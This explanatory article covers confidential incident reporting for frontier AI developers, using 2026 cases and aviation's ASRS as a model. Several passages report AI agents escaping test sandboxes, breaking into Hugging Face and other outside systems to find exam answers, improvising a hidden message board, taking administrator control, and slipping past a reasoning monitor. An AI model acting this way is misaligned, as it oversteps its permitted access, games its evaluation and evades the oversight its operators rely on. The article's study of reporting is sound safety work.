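# Confidential Incident Reporting for Frontier AI Developers: How Sensitive Reports Are Gathered, Held and Published

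## What is confidential incident reporting, and why has it become an issue for AI developers?

In confidential incident reporting, people or organisations report failures and close calls to a trusted body that promises not to reveal who they are. Others can then learn from a mistake without the person who admitted it suffering for doing so. Aviation, nuclear power, medicine and cybersecurity all have such schemes. In 2026 governments and industry groups began to propose and build them for frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models. Interest grew that summer, when OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that models under test had broken into other organisations' computers.

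### The basic terms

Suppose a bus driver passes a red light because an overgrown tree hides it. If the bus hits a cyclist, that is an incident, an event that causes harm or breaks a limit set to prevent harm. If the junction is empty, some reporting schemes would record a near miss, an event that could foreseeably have become an incident but did not. Stricter schemes would still record an incident, because the red light is a limit set to prevent harm.

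A report is mandatory if a law requires it, as when a bus company must report every injury. The driver doesn't have to mention the empty junction, so her report is voluntary if she does. If she gives her name to a road-safety body that keeps it private, her report is confidential, and the body can call her back to ask where the tree stands. If she sends an unsigned note instead, her report is anonymous. Her name can't be leaked because nobody has it, but this also means that nobody can ask her questions. A scheme is non-punitive if filing a report does not lead to punishment, within stated exceptions. For instance, the bus company might promise not to discipline any driver who reports her own error unless she had been drinking. These properties can be combined freely. A law can require a report and also keep it from the public, and a company can promise not to sack a driver but still tell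 other staff her name.

The most specific American definitions of AI incidents and near misses come from voluntary guidance published on 16 October 2026 by the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, the National Security Agency and the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* gives their wording. A control incident occurs when one or more AI agents (systems that carry out long tasks with little supervision) take "significant uninstructed actions" that compromise the limits or the human oversight their operator imposed. Actions that the operator or an attacker directed do not count as uninstructed, so an agent that obeys malicious instructions planted in a web page has not caused a control incident. A control near miss is an event that fell short of a control incident but created a reasonably foreseeable or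 imminent risk of one.

The agencies' test does not require harm to outsiders, as Hoefer (2026) points out in *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance*. In one of Hoefer's examples, an Anthropic model was asked to fill in a practice copy of a US government form. When the practice copy failed to load, the model found the real form on a State Department website and submitted it there. It filed 20 incomplete visa applications in May and August. The department processed none of them and said that its systems had stayed secure, but the episode looks very much like a control incident.

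### Sharing, reporting and response

The Frontier Model Forum is an industry body whose information-sharing pilot covers Anthropic, Amazon, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Its *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) distinguishes three activities that people often confuse. Information sharing is a continuing exchange of safety knowledge among peers. Incident reporting means formally notifying an authority after a particular event, usually because a law or agreement requires it. Incident response means containing the damage and recovering from it.

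A confidential scheme for near misses fits none of these neatly. It resembles incident reporting in that a particular event triggers the report, which goes to one recipient, the custodian, that stores it and decides who sees it. But filing is usually voluntary and the aim is for everyone to learn, which is what the Forum means by sharing.

How an event is classified can affect whether a company must report it. The Forum wants near misses kept to voluntary channels, and warns that companies will withhold information if joining a sharing group exposes them to a legal duty to report. *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a brief from the AI governance think tank GovAI, recommends that lawmakers extend mandatory reporting to near misses. To encourage candour, it also recommends that they pilot safe harbours, which are legal promises to spare a party certain penalties if it meets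 set conditions. The Forum's members would be subject to the duty it opposes, which is a reason to treat its preference with some caution. Its concern about volume is harder to dismiss, given how many cases the companies turn out to have.

### Reports by individuals and reports by firms

Most long-running incident reporting schemes, such as the Aviation Safety Reporting System in the United States, take reports from individuals. Proposals for frontier AI would mostly take them from companies, and this difference matters more than it may seem.

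A driver or a pilot mainly fears losing her job or her licence, and a promise not to punish her removes much of that fear. A company fears lawsuits, regulators, customers and competitors, and its managers and lawyers will probably read its report before it goes out. A company is also harder to keep anonymous than a driver, who is one of thousands. If a town has two bus companies and a published note says that "a bus company" has trouble with a hidden signal on its riverside route, anyone with a timetable can identify the company. An employee of a frontier developer who reports alone faces both problems, since the employee may lose their job and the report may reveal the employer. Such employees are often not free to talk. When Anthropic engaged METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, to investigate Anthropic's own incidents, Anthropic had to state explicitly that its staff were permitted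 to share confidential information.

### The Hugging Face incident

Hugging Face runs a platform where developers publish AI models and datasets. On 16 July 2026, the company announced in its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) that it had detected and stopped an intrusion into part of its production systems by a swarm of automated agents. Hugging Face reconstructed the attack from a log of more than 17,000 events and informed law enforcement, but it could not tell which model had powered the agents.

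On 21 July OpenAI (2026) announced that the models were its own. It had been testing them on a cybersecurity exam inside a sandbox, an isolated environment meant to have no open internet access. The models escaped the sandbox and broke into Hugging Face to look for the answers.

OpenAI's technical report of 26 August describes how the two companies linked the intrusion to OpenAI. On 17 July, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the intrusion had affected its data. Two days later, an alert went off on OpenAI's research systems. On 20 July, OpenAI's responders found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had left behind, and Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of them. Hugging Face had also found the name of an OpenAI server in its own evidence, so it might eventually have traced the source itself, but nobody outside the two companies had either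 piece of evidence.

Outsiders were even less likely to learn what had happened inside OpenAI before the break-in. In late May an internal team saw an agent using a message board that agents had improvised inside a server meant for downloading software. The team also saw agents accessing the internet where this was against the rules. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alert. Responders traced the activity to the cybersecurity exam, and the on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop it. On 5 July responders found that agents had taken administrator-level control of the server. OpenAI took the server offline and closed the holes it knew of. It resumed testing on 7 July, and agents reached the internet again the next day.

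OpenAI did not mention the message board or the earlier alerts in its announcement of 21 July or in the updates it added a week later. Both became public in August because OpenAI chose to publish them. The account is largely the company's own, though the security firm CrowdStrike helped to validate key findings, and METR and Redwood Research published a separate report on the models' behaviour.

What an incident report includes can depend on who files it. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the leaders who handled the July outage did not know about the message board or did not understand what it meant. If they had filed a report for the company on 6 July, it would have left out the most important fact, however honest they were. A member of the team that had watched the agents in May could have reported it.

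OpenAI's disclosure affected at least one competitor. Anthropic reviewed more than 141,000 of its own test runs after OpenAI's announcement, according to Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026). Nine days after the announcement, Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reported three cases in which its Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real organisations' systems, and urged other laboratories to do similar reviews. Anthropic later found a fourth case, from January, which had gone unnoticed for months. None of this depended on a reporting law. GovAI observes that, although several jurisdictions already require reports, the public learned of the recent incidents only through outside research and disclosures by developers, breached companies and government evaluators. California officials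 said the Hugging Face incident fell below their threshold for mandatory reporting, but OpenAI did notify the European authorities.

### What a useful report contains

Proposals for this kind of reporting predate the 2026 incidents. In *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (2024), Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues suggested that developers report incidents and near misses, including their causes and the response, to governments, other developers and independent experts. Commercially sensitive details about how a company builds its models would go only to governments. The 2026 incidents show how hard it is to decide which details to restrict, because the facts that explain a failure tend to be the ones that somebody could misuse.

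Readers need the prompts, the instructions that the developer gave the model, to tell whether an action was uninstructed and therefore whether there was a control incident at all. In Anthropic's four cases, the prompts told Claude that it had no internet access, and none of them stated which systems it was allowed to attack. An investigator needs to know both facts. But a rival could learn from the same material how the company tests its models and what it trains them to do. OpenAI's report, for example, revealed an unreleased research model that the company had trained for persistence and for collaboration among agents.

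Agent logs, the step-by-step records of what a model did, may be the only good evidence of an incident. ExecutiveGov's *NIST Identifies AI Incident Response and Security Gaps* reports that participants in a NIST workshop noted that AI systems can produce different outputs under similar conditions, which makes incidents hard to reproduce. But a log of a break-in also shows readers how to carry one out, and it sometimes contains live passwords. After commercial AI services blocked Hugging Face's log as dangerous, the company analysed it with a model on its own machines, and considered it a benefit that the credentials stayed there.

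Other developers most want a description of the safeguards that failed, and attackers want it too. OpenAI's agents got out through a previously unknown flaw in Artifactory, a commercial product that other companies use, and any precise account would have put those companies at risk until the vendor fixed it. Anthropic tested monitors that read a model's written reasoning for signs of trouble, and found that they would have missed its most worrying incident because the model's reasoning led the monitor to treat the whole environment as simulated. Developers with similar monitors ought to know this, but the same information would help anyone trying to evade them.

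Companies also have reason to be wary of publishing who knew what, and when. Hoefer notes that an account of what engineers knew and which safeguards fell short could be as valuable to a plaintiff, regulator or prosecutor as to someone trying to prevent the next incident. For example, the advice of 27 June not to stop the test explains a great deal about how the incident happened, but it would also interest any lawyer acting for a victim. Disclosure also led to press coverage that a vaguer account would have avoided. On the day the technical report appeared, Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) led with the signals that OpenAI had missed or failed to act on.

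### Tens of thousands of cases

In late September, *Top AI companies probing tens of thousands of security incidents* (Mills, 2026) reported, citing unnamed sources, that OpenAI, Anthropic and security researchers were examining tens of thousands of episodes in which models had taken steps that outside evaluators would consider problematic. The companies had published only a small part of these. OpenAI had disclosed six incidents ten days earlier, as Mother Jones' *Rest assured* (2026) noted.

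The gap may partly reflect concealment, but much depends on what the larger number includes. It covers internal tests as well as real use, and failed attempts to get round a safeguard as well as successful ones. Some cases come from exercises similar to red-teaming, in which staff deliberately try to make a model misbehave. Most of the cases are not known to have caused harm outside the companies. The total also depends on how many tests are run. Mills cites a figure from Anthropic for its Opus 5.5 model, which tried to escape its sandbox in 1.5 per cent of runs in an adversarial experiment where the task had no other solution. At that rate, a million runs would produce 15,000 cases.

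A stricter definition gives a much lower count. Anthropic searched roughly 481 million transcripts for signs that a model had reached the internet, then had Claude review the 9.2 million that the first pass flagged. It found the same four incidents and no others of similar or greater severity. *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents*, a TechRadar opinion piece by an executive at a security company, gives figures in between: about 30 accounts that four laboratories disclosed between July and October, about half of which reached an outside party, and probably more than 80 by the executive's own tally. A total therefore means little unless whoever publishes it also states what they counted.

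OpenAI's own chronology is one reason to keep failed attempts on the list, even though they make it longer. On 8 May an agent tried to trick the software server into fetching a page from the internet for it, and failed. By 26 May other agents had made the same type of trick work. OpenAI concedes that, with hindsight, some of the early signals could have led it to respond sooner.

### Three problems for a confidential scheme

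The first problem is getting candid reports. After the July incident, Peter Wildeford, head of policy at the AI Policy Institute, argued that governments cannot rely on companies to volunteer useful safety information, according to Common Dreams. OpenAI did volunteer a good deal, but only after Hugging Face had gone public and the two companies had matched their evidence, and it is impossible to know what it would have published otherwise. Kolt and colleagues proposed sharing information only with developers that contribute some themselves. This would give a company a reason to file a report, but less reason to include details such as the 27 June advice.

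Candid reports need protection once they are submitted. A custodian that gathered full reports from several developers would hold attack methods, unpatched flaws, training secrets and admissions of fault in one place, where a single theft or court order could expose them all.

Lastly, the lessons have to be shared without exposing the reporter. According to The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices*, the federal guidance asks developers to share control incidents and near misses voluntarily with the agencies and, where appropriate, to give the public details as early as feasible. The Frontier Model Forum's pilot includes half a dozen companies, so removing a company's name from a report does very little to hide its identity. If a custodian had published a note in June about agents that turned a software server into a message board, without naming the company,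 other developers might have checked their own servers. Every competitor would also have tried to guess which of about six companies was involved.

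## How does a confidential scheme turn a report into a public lesson?

American aviation has been working on the same three problems since April 1976, when NASA began running the Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS). Pilots, air traffic controllers, mechanics and cabin crew use it to report their own mistakes and any hazards they notice. Railways, hospitals and fire services have since built schemes on the same pattern, and some advocates of near-miss reporting for AI want to follow them.

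### The crash of TWA Flight 514

On 1 December 1974 a Trans World Airlines (TWA) Boeing 727 bound for Washington diverted to Dulles airport because of strong crosswinds. A controller cleared the crew for the approach but gave them no altitude. The crew took this to mean they could descend at once to 1,800 feet, which was safe only much nearer the airport. The aircraft hit a ridge about 25 nautical miles west of Dulles, and all 92 people on board died.

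Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had misunderstood the same clearance in the same place, narrowly missed the mountain and landed safely. The crew told United through its new internal reporting programme, and United warned its own pilots. But as NASA's *50 Years of Turning Safety Reports Into Safer Skies* (2026) recounts, there was no system for passing such a warning to pilots at other airlines.

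Airlines had no channel between them, but TWA and United had both raised the hazard with the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US aviation regulator. In 1970 TWA wrote to the FAA that pilots and controllers might read such clearances differently and that the results could be disastrous. United spoke to FAA staff at Dulles about its near miss. According to Linda Connell, who directed ASRS until 2018 and tells the story in AOPA's *Secret is safe*, the FAA said it didn't know what to do with the information. Both airlines and the regulator knew something about the hazard, but nobody had the job of putting it together. Witnesses at the public hearing after the crash also said that pilots and controllers kept quiet about hazards because they feared punishment.

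### The regulator's own attempt

In spring 1975 the FAA started its own reporting programme. On the report form, it promised to take no disciplinary action over incidents reported within five days. According to AOPA, the FAA had received no reports after six months.

Pilots did not trust the FAA to receive their reports. *The Aviation Safety Reporting System* (Eisenbraun, 1980) traces their suspicion to an earlier FAA study of near collisions. People who had supplied information for that study believed the agency had manipulated some of it and left some out. The Air Line Pilots Association, a pilots' union, told the FAA that the system would not work if the FAA received the reports, and suggested NASA instead.

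NASA had no power to punish pilots, and its researchers wanted the data for their work on human error. The FAA agreed to pay for the system and to keep offering protection from discipline, while NASA would collect the reports and act as what both agencies called an "honest broker". The FAA then asked the main aviation organisations for their support. They agreed to recommend the scheme to their members after the FAA removed the names of airlines and the make and model of aircraft from the database.

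In its first three months under NASA, the system received 1,464 reports. The five-day promise had barely changed, so the change of recipient probably explains much of the difference. But the organisations' endorsement and the removal of airline names came at about the same time and may also have contributed.

### What happens to a report

Gabriel Accascina, a pilot and former United Nations official, describes a typical report in CircleID's *Safe for Whom?*. He was flying in California when another radio call drowned out the part of a controller's message that distinguished "you are cleared" from "remain clear". He took the message as permission and clipped the corner of controlled airspace that the controller had told him to avoid. Nothing came of it, but the same misunderstanding on a busier day could have caused a collision.

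A report like this takes about half an hour to write, online or on paper. An identification strip on the form carries the reporter's name and contact details. NASA stamps the report with the date, and two analysts read it within five working days. They look for crimes and accidents, which the scheme does not cover. They send reports of crimes to the Department of Justice and reports of accidents to the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates crashes. Both kinds also go to the FAA, and every copy includes the reporter's name.

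The analysts also look for urgent hazards and group separate reports of the same event. NASA's *ASRS Program Briefing* explains that they put every report into a broad category but choose only some for full analysis. If one of those is unclear, an analyst can telephone the reporter. In Accascina's case, the analyst might have asked which words got through and how crowded the frequency was. Such calls used to be fairly common. By Eisenbraun's account, about 16 per cent of reports needed one in 1979, and the analysts reached roughly 70 per cent of the people they tried.

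NASA then returns the identification strip to the reporter and, except in cases of crime or accident, keeps no copy. The analyst deletes anything else that could identify the reporter or other people involved. Airport names become "ZZZ". A second check follows, and once the record is complete, NASA destroys the original.

The order of these steps gives NASA the benefits of both confidential and anonymous reports. Analysts know who the reporter is while they work and can ask questions, but afterwards they hold no name that anyone could steal or demand. The reporter keeps the returned strip as proof of filing, which matters if the FAA starts asking questions. FAA's *Aviation Safety Reporting Program* (2021), the circular that sets out the current terms, records no breach of confidentiality since NASA began running the system.

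During the full analysis, the analyst also codes the report by describing the event and its causes in standard terms, so that other people can find similar cases. Coded records go into a database that anyone can search. Few reports get that far (about 7 per cent in 2018, according to AOPA), so most reporters never see theirs published. Those reports can still help analysts notice a pattern.

### Getting the lesson to people who can use it

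ASRS cannot order anyone to fix a hazard, so when its analysts find one, they send a de-identified alert to whoever has the authority to fix it, such as an airport, a manufacturer or an office of the FAA. They send alert bulletins for urgent matters and "For Your Information" notices for lesser ones, and the staff discuss some of both with the FAA in a monthly call. Eisenbraun writes that in the early years the staff issued a bulletin only if the report was credible, the danger did not come from negligence, and a technical fix was possible.

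Many of the fixes are small. After a notice in 2023, Los Angeles airport agreed to enlarge and move a painted "X" that pilots might misread in bad weather. Another notice led the FAA to correct a chart that didn't match the controllers' chart on which direction aircraft should circle. Connell describes a solar power plant in the California desert whose mirrors were blinding pilots overhead. The FAA had approved the plant, but reports to ASRS led to an alert, the warnings reached the state energy commission, and the operators eventually turned the mirrors. In February 2026, NASA received 8,846 reports and issued 36 alerts.

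Other pilots learn from *CALLBACK*, a free monthly bulletin that prints extracts from reports with comments on what went wrong. According to *Flying*, the bulletin is named after the analysts' telephone calls and first came out in July 1979. The August issue, NASA's *General Aviation in Complex Airspace* (2026), covers small aircraft in crowded airspace, where mistakes like Accascina's happen. A reader of such an extract learns to question an unclear instruction without knowing who misheard it or where. NASA counts more than 1.5 million reads of the bulletin a year.

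The staff consider this return of information more important than efficient collection. In NASA's *ASRS*, a paper on the case for confidential reporting, they argue that people keep filing reports when they can see that somebody uses them. AOPA credits the reports with helping to show that controllers should state an altitude when they clear a crew for an approach. TWA 514's clearance did not include one. It is harder to establish that such changes prevent accidents than that they were made.

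### Volume, staff and cost

ASRS received about 400 reports a month in its early days and 106,087 in 2023. By April 2026 it had received more than 2.3 million in total. NASA's *Supporting Statement*, which the agency prepared in 2025 to renew its permission to collect the reports, puts the yearly intake at up to 126,000.

About 107,100 of those, or 85 per cent, no longer come directly from the person who wrote them. Pilots and other staff file with their airline's own safety programme, and the airline forwards selected parts of the report to NASA electronically. NASA still counts the individuals as the reporters, but destroying its copy of a report does not remove every record of it, because the airline has its own.

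Processing all this costs about $3 million a year, or roughly $24 a report. In 2018 the staff were 28 full-time and part-time employees of a contractor, Booz Allen Hamilton. Most had worked in aviation for many years, and NASA describes the professional staff as retired controllers, retired mechanics, and active and retired pilots. Students from San Jose State University helped with the first screening.

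### What the reporter gets in return

Pilots receive two kinds of protection. The first is a federal regulation that bars the FAA from using an ASRS report, or anything derived from it, in an enforcement action unless the report concerns an accident or a crime. NASA also promises not to give the FAA anything that might reveal who was involved. But if the FAA learns of the same event from a controller or a radar recording, it is free to act.

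A waiver of penalties then limits what it can do. The FAA may still find that the pilot broke a rule, but it will impose neither a fine nor a suspension of her licence if she meets four conditions:

- The violation was inadvertent and not deliberate.
- It did not involve a crime or an accident, and did not show that she lacks the qualifications or competence to fly.
- The FAA has not found her in violation of aviation law or regulations in any enforcement action during the five years before the event.
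- She can prove that she sent NASA a written report within 10 days of the violation, or of the date when she knew or should have known about it.

A pilot can file any number of reports without using up the waiver. But when the FAA waives a penalty, it can still record the violation, and a pilot with a recorded violation cannot have another penalty waived for five years. In practice, she can rely on the waiver about once every five years.

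The wording about what the pilot knew came later. Inspectors often called weeks after a flight, and a pilot who first learned of the problem then had already missed the deadline. Many officials applied the waiver to these pilots anyway, as AOPA explains, and the FAA made the practice official in its 2011 circular.

Under the original terms, one report filed on time protected everyone involved in the event, so a pilot could describe a colleague's error without getting the colleague into trouble. In 1979 the head of the FAA, Langhorne Bond, proposed abolishing what he called "blanket immunity" because the agency believed it prevented proper enforcement of its rules. Aviation groups objected strongly, and Bond settled for a compromise. The present waiver covers only the person who files the report. Air traffic controllers have a separate arrangement.

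Many pilots surely file mainly to protect themselves, but according to AOPA, about 42 per cent of reports have nothing to do with a broken rule.

### Which features would work for AI

NASA's researchers designed ASRS to be voluntary, confidential, non-punitive and independent. A group of frontier developers could have a scheme with all four properties. But ASRS also benefits from conditions in aviation that nobody designed, which are harder to reproduce.

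The neutral recipient is the feature of ASRS that transfers best to AI. A custodian for AI reports could be a body that has no power to fine developers, does not compete with them and wants the data for research. Such a body would be as useful with six reporters as with 100,000. The FAA's failure in 1975 suggests that promising leniency is not enough if reporters distrust the recipient. Accascina sees no equivalent of NASA in the Shared AI Findings Exchange, a reporting system proposed by the Linux Foundation, because its participating organisations would be at the centre and governments would only observe. A neutral recipient can still work closely with the industry. Representatives of aviation groups sit on an advisory committee that reviews changes to ASRS, and NASA's paper gives them much of the credit for persuading their members to use it.

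Telephone calls, coding, alerts and a public bulletin would also transfer, but they would be harder to carry out. An analyst can understand a misheard clearance from a page of text, while an AI incident may require thousands of lines of agent logs, and the people best able to read them tend to work for the developers. Destroying the original logs would also be riskier, because the custodian might lose evidence whose meaning becomes clear only later. Anthropic, for example, found break-ins it had missed when it went back through its old test runs. But keeping the logs would mean holding material that identifies the developer.

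The number of reporters makes a larger difference. Airline and air taxi pilots alone sent ASRS 4,695 reports in February 2026. They fly similar aircraft under the same rules, so an analyst can delete the airline, the aircraft and the airport and still describe a mistake that any of those pilots might have made. AI developers have plenty of incidents to report, but there are very few developers, and each builds its test systems differently. Removing everything particular to the company may therefore leave little to learn from.

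A pilot also has a personal licence at stake, and the FAA can easily deliver what it promises because it both suspends licences and offers the waiver. AI engineers have no such licence, and much of what a developer fears comes from people a regulator does not control, such as customers, competitors and anyone who might sue. Stein-Perlman, Lodemann and colleagues, in a collection of proposals for AI incident reporting, quote a 2023 article by Kris Shrishak that recommends limited immunity from fines for reporting near misses, with a receipt much like the ASRS strip. That could help where a regulator has the power to fine, but, like the FAA's waiver, it would not protect against a lawsuit. ASRS seldom faces this problem because it excludes accidents, which produce most of the victims.

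Pilots also have reason to file because their mistakes may show up on radar. A pilot who has strayed into the wrong airspace knows that a controller may have seen her, and filing a report can protect her from a penalty. In a comment on Accascina's article, CircleID reader Justin Philip Flores pointed out that an AI oversight body relying on volunteers would have no comparable leverage, since the public learned of the recent incidents only when the companies chose to disclose them. Flores also doubted that lawmakers would offer AI companies immunity after the summer's incidents. Fear of detection is not the only motive for filing, since 42 per cent of ASRS reports involve no violation, but the people who file those reports risk very little. A developer takes a real risk by admitting to an unnoticed failure, and silence is usually safer if nobody else can detect it.

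The terms of the waiver would fit a company badly too. The waiver works about once in five years, and a developer with thousands of questionable episodes could use it up almost immediately. The 10-day limit depends on when the reporter knew, but one team at a company can know something that another does not. This happened at OpenAI with the agents' message board, and it is not obvious when the 10 days would have started in that case. "Inadvertent" is also an awkward word for an action that a model chose and its developer did not intend.

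The ASRS exclusions would probably shut out the worst cases. Breaking into another company's computers causes harm and may be a crime, so under aviation's rules a report of the Hugging Face intrusion would have gone to the authorities with OpenAI's name on it. A report of the message board in May might well have qualified. A scheme that copied ASRS closely would deal mostly with warning signs, and mandatory reporting laws would have to cover the rest. That division has worked in aviation, where filing with NASA does not excuse anyone from making the reports that other rules require.

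The airlines' forwarding arrangement may be a better model for AI than a lone pilot writing to NASA. Staff at a developer could file reports in an internal system that automatically sent copies to an outside custodian, before managers and lawyers had settled on the company's account. The person who saw the message board would have had somewhere to report it. NASA's paper warns that when companies run their own programmes, worries about liability can distort an investigation, and a company may suppress information that would embarrass it or help a competitor. Automatic copying would reduce the risk of suppression only if the company could not choose what to leave out, and airlines do choose which parts of a report to send. Copying also would not make the employer any harder to recognise.

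## Does confidential reporting prevent accidents?

Reports to ASRS have led to many small repairs. Showing whether they reduce accidents is much harder, partly because the number of reports is a poor measure of danger.

### Why counts of reports mislead

ASRS receives about 22 times as many reports a year as it did in its early days, but flying has plainly not become 22 times as dangerous. The number of reports depends on how many events happen and what share of them people report, and a custodian cannot separate the two from the number of reports alone.

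The number of reports can rise even when flying becomes safer, because crews may report a larger share of their close calls. Suppose an airline's crews have 200 close calls in a year and report 10 per cent of them, so the safety office receives 20 reports. The next year it receives 40. The crews may have had 200 close calls again and reported 20 per cent, which would mean they had become more candid. They may have had 400 and reported 10 per cent, which would mean flying had become twice as dangerous. Or they may have had 100 and reported 40 per cent, which would mean flying had become half as dangerous.

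Comparisons between companies based on report counts are misleading in the same way. An airline that has 100 close calls and reports 60 looks four times as bad as one that has 300 and reports 15. If a regulator ranked the two by their reports, the first airline would soon start filing fewer.

People also choose which events to report. A pilot is more likely to report a mistake that radar may have caught, and she can't report a helicopter she never saw. The mix of causes in a database may therefore differ from the mix across all events. Correcting for this requires a second count that doesn't depend on people's willingness to report. Hospitals can use patients' records, and airports can use radar.

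### What hospital records reveal

In 2012 HHS OIG, the inspector general's office of the US health department, estimated that hospitals' incident reporting systems had captured only 14 per cent of the events that harmed patients on Medicare, the federal insurance programme that mainly covers people over 65. Hospital administrators attributed most of the gap to staff not recognising events as reportable, which they said was the case for 61 per cent of all the events. Another 25 per cent were of a kind that staff commonly reported but had not reported in that case. Administrators may not know when their staff are afraid to report, so fear could account for more of the gap than these figures suggest.

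HHS OIG returned to the question in *Hospitals Did Not Capture Half of Patient Harm Events* (July 2025). It had identified 299 harm events among 770 patients who left hospital in October 2018, and it asked the hospitals whether their own systems had captured them. Advisory Board's *Hospitals overlook almost half of patient harm events* (2025) reports that 154 hospitals answered in 2023, covering 266 events. They had missed 49 per cent of these, and for another 16 per cent the answer was unclear. That leaves 94 events, or about 35 per cent, that the hospitals are known to have captured.

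The later study counted an event as captured if any surveillance system had detected it, even if nobody had filed a report, so the two studies don't show that candour more than doubled. Hospitals in that study also answered about five years after the event, which may explain some of the unclear cases. Both studies identify hospitals' narrow definitions of harm as a main cause of the gap.

Hospitals often took no action after a harm event was captured. According to Fierce Healthcare's *More than half of patient harm events missed by hospital surveillance systems*, 48 of the captured events had enough information to trace what happened next, and hospitals investigated 17 of them and made changes after 11. If those proportions held generally, only about 8 in every 100 harm events would lead a hospital to change anything.

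Legal duties did not ensure reporting either. Federal or state rules required hospitals to report 15 of the 94 captured events to an outside authority, and HHS OIG's *Hospitals Reported Few Captured Patient Harm Events to CMS and States* found that they had reported 5 of the 15. The sample is tiny, but the hospitals already knew about these events.

Meanwhile, the share of patients harmed barely changed. HHS OIG's *Adverse Events in Hospitals* reports that 27 per cent of hospitalised Medicare patients suffered harm in October 2008 and about a quarter did in October 2018. These figures are not a fair test of reporting, because there was no comparison group and the patients of 2018 may have been sicker. But a process that leads to changes after 8 in 100 events could hardly have made a large difference to the total.

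### Why airline safety is hard to credit to reporting

Aviation has better evidence that people will file reports and that others will use them. Airlines run their own schemes under the Aviation Safety Action Program (ASAP) and forward the reports to ASRS. At PSA Airlines, for example, a committee of managers, union representatives and FAA staff reviews pilots' reports. Air traffic controllers have a similar scheme. A national programme, ASIAS, then pools de-identified reports with flight and radar data. It grew from 42 participants in 2012 to more than 250 in 2024, including 45 airlines.

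Growth of that kind shows that companies think sharing is worth the trouble, but not that fewer people die. *An Assessment of NASA's National Aviation Operations Monitoring Service* (National Academies, 2009) argues for learning from flights on which somebody acted in time to prevent an accident, but claims only that this might allow better pilot training.

The FAA makes a stronger claim for the Commercial Aviation Safety Team, a joint government and industry body formed in 1997. The team uses voluntary reports to look for risks before they cause crashes, and airlines then adopt its remedies. Yet the FAA's *Out Front on Airline Safety* credits progress to the team's work along with new aircraft, regulations and other activities. All of these reached the same airlines over the same years, so there is no comparison group of airlines that had the new aircraft and rules but not the reports.

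Accidents are also too rare to settle the matter. NHTSA (2016), the American road-safety regulator, says aviation turned to voluntary data because commercial accidents were few and had no common causes. The same scarcity makes it hard to measure whether reporting works. Suppose a country averages two fatal airline crashes a decade. If crashes happen independently, about one decade in seven will pass without one by luck alone. If a reporting scheme then halves the risk, more than six decades in ten will still contain at least one crash. Neither a crash-free decade nor a single crash is therefore more than weak evidence about whether the scheme works.

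A single disaster can still reveal where a scheme broke down, provided that investigators can reconstruct who knew what.

### The collision over the Potomac

On the evening of 29 January 2025, a PSA Airlines jet collided with an Army Black Hawk helicopter as the jet was about to land at Reagan National Airport in Washington. All 67 people on the two aircraft died. The helicopter was following Route 4, a charted path along the east bank of the Potomac River, which passed under the approach to runway 33. A helicopter flying directly over the shoreline at the route's maximum altitude of 200 feet would have been about 75 feet below a landing aircraft. The gap was smaller further out over the river.

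Pilots had complained about helicopters there for decades. Good Morning America found a report from 1993 in which an airline captain described a daily problem and "an accident waiting to happen". In April 2024 another crew told ASRS that they had passed about 300 feet above a helicopter that no controller had mentioned. The crew suggested timing approaches to keep planes and helicopters apart.

The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) searched the radar data and every collection of reports it could find. The following counts of close encounters between aeroplanes and helicopters near the airport come from its *Midair Collision over the Potomac River* (2026), with averages converted to yearly figures where necessary.

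| Source | Period | Encounters | Average per year | Who had access |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ASRS reports | 1988–2024 | 33 | 0.9 | Anyone |
| Pilots' reports to airlines (ASAP) | Feb 2020–Oct 2024 | 85 | 18 | Airlines, ASIAS |
| Controllers' voluntary reports | Jan 2011–Aug 2023 | 26 | 2 | FAA, ASIAS |
| Controllers' mandatory reports | Mar 2013–Mar 2024 | 90 | 8 | FAA, ASIAS |
| Army near-miss reports | Oct 2019–Feb 2025 | 0 | 0 | Army |
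| Radar, under 1 nautical mile apart and 400 feet vertically | Oct 2021–Dec 2024 | 15,214 | about 4,680 | FAA, ASIAS |
| Radar, under 1,500 feet apart and 200 feet vertically | Oct 2021–Dec 2024 | 85 | about 26 | FAA, ASIAS |

Many of the 4,680 encounters gave pilots nothing unusual to report, because one pilot could see the other aircraft and was keeping clear of it with the controller's permission. Comparing that total with the 18 reports therefore doesn't show that pilots reported almost nothing. The gap looks modest for the closest encounters, with 18 reports a year against 26 events, although the two lists may describe quite different events. Without an agreed definition of a close call, nobody can say whether pilots reported most of them or very few.

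### Who had the warnings, and why nobody acted

The Army knew the least. It took no part in ASIAS, did not ask the FAA for data, and had no programme for monitoring its helicopters' flights. Its pilots had a system for reporting near misses, but the brigade that flew around Washington filed no hazard reports in the year before the crash. Fear doesn't seem to explain this, since the NTSB found that the units were generally non-punitive and that people felt able to raise concerns with their commanders. It cites research in which pilots who did not report gave as their reasons the effort involved, possible consequences for themselves, and doubt that anything would change. Even if Army pilots had filed reports, few people would have had time to read them. The battalion's safety officer devoted only about a quarter of his safety work to aviation.

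PSA Airlines reviewed its pilots' reports and its flight data, but it had no access to the FAA's radar measurements, and it did not identify a heightened risk of collision with helicopters. The controllers' union had agreements to share reports with 35 airlines but with no military operators. Some helicopter operators did not know that they had set off collision alarms in passing airliners. One operator changed its procedures when it learned of this, which is perhaps the best evidence in the case that information can prevent danger when it reaches someone who can act on it.

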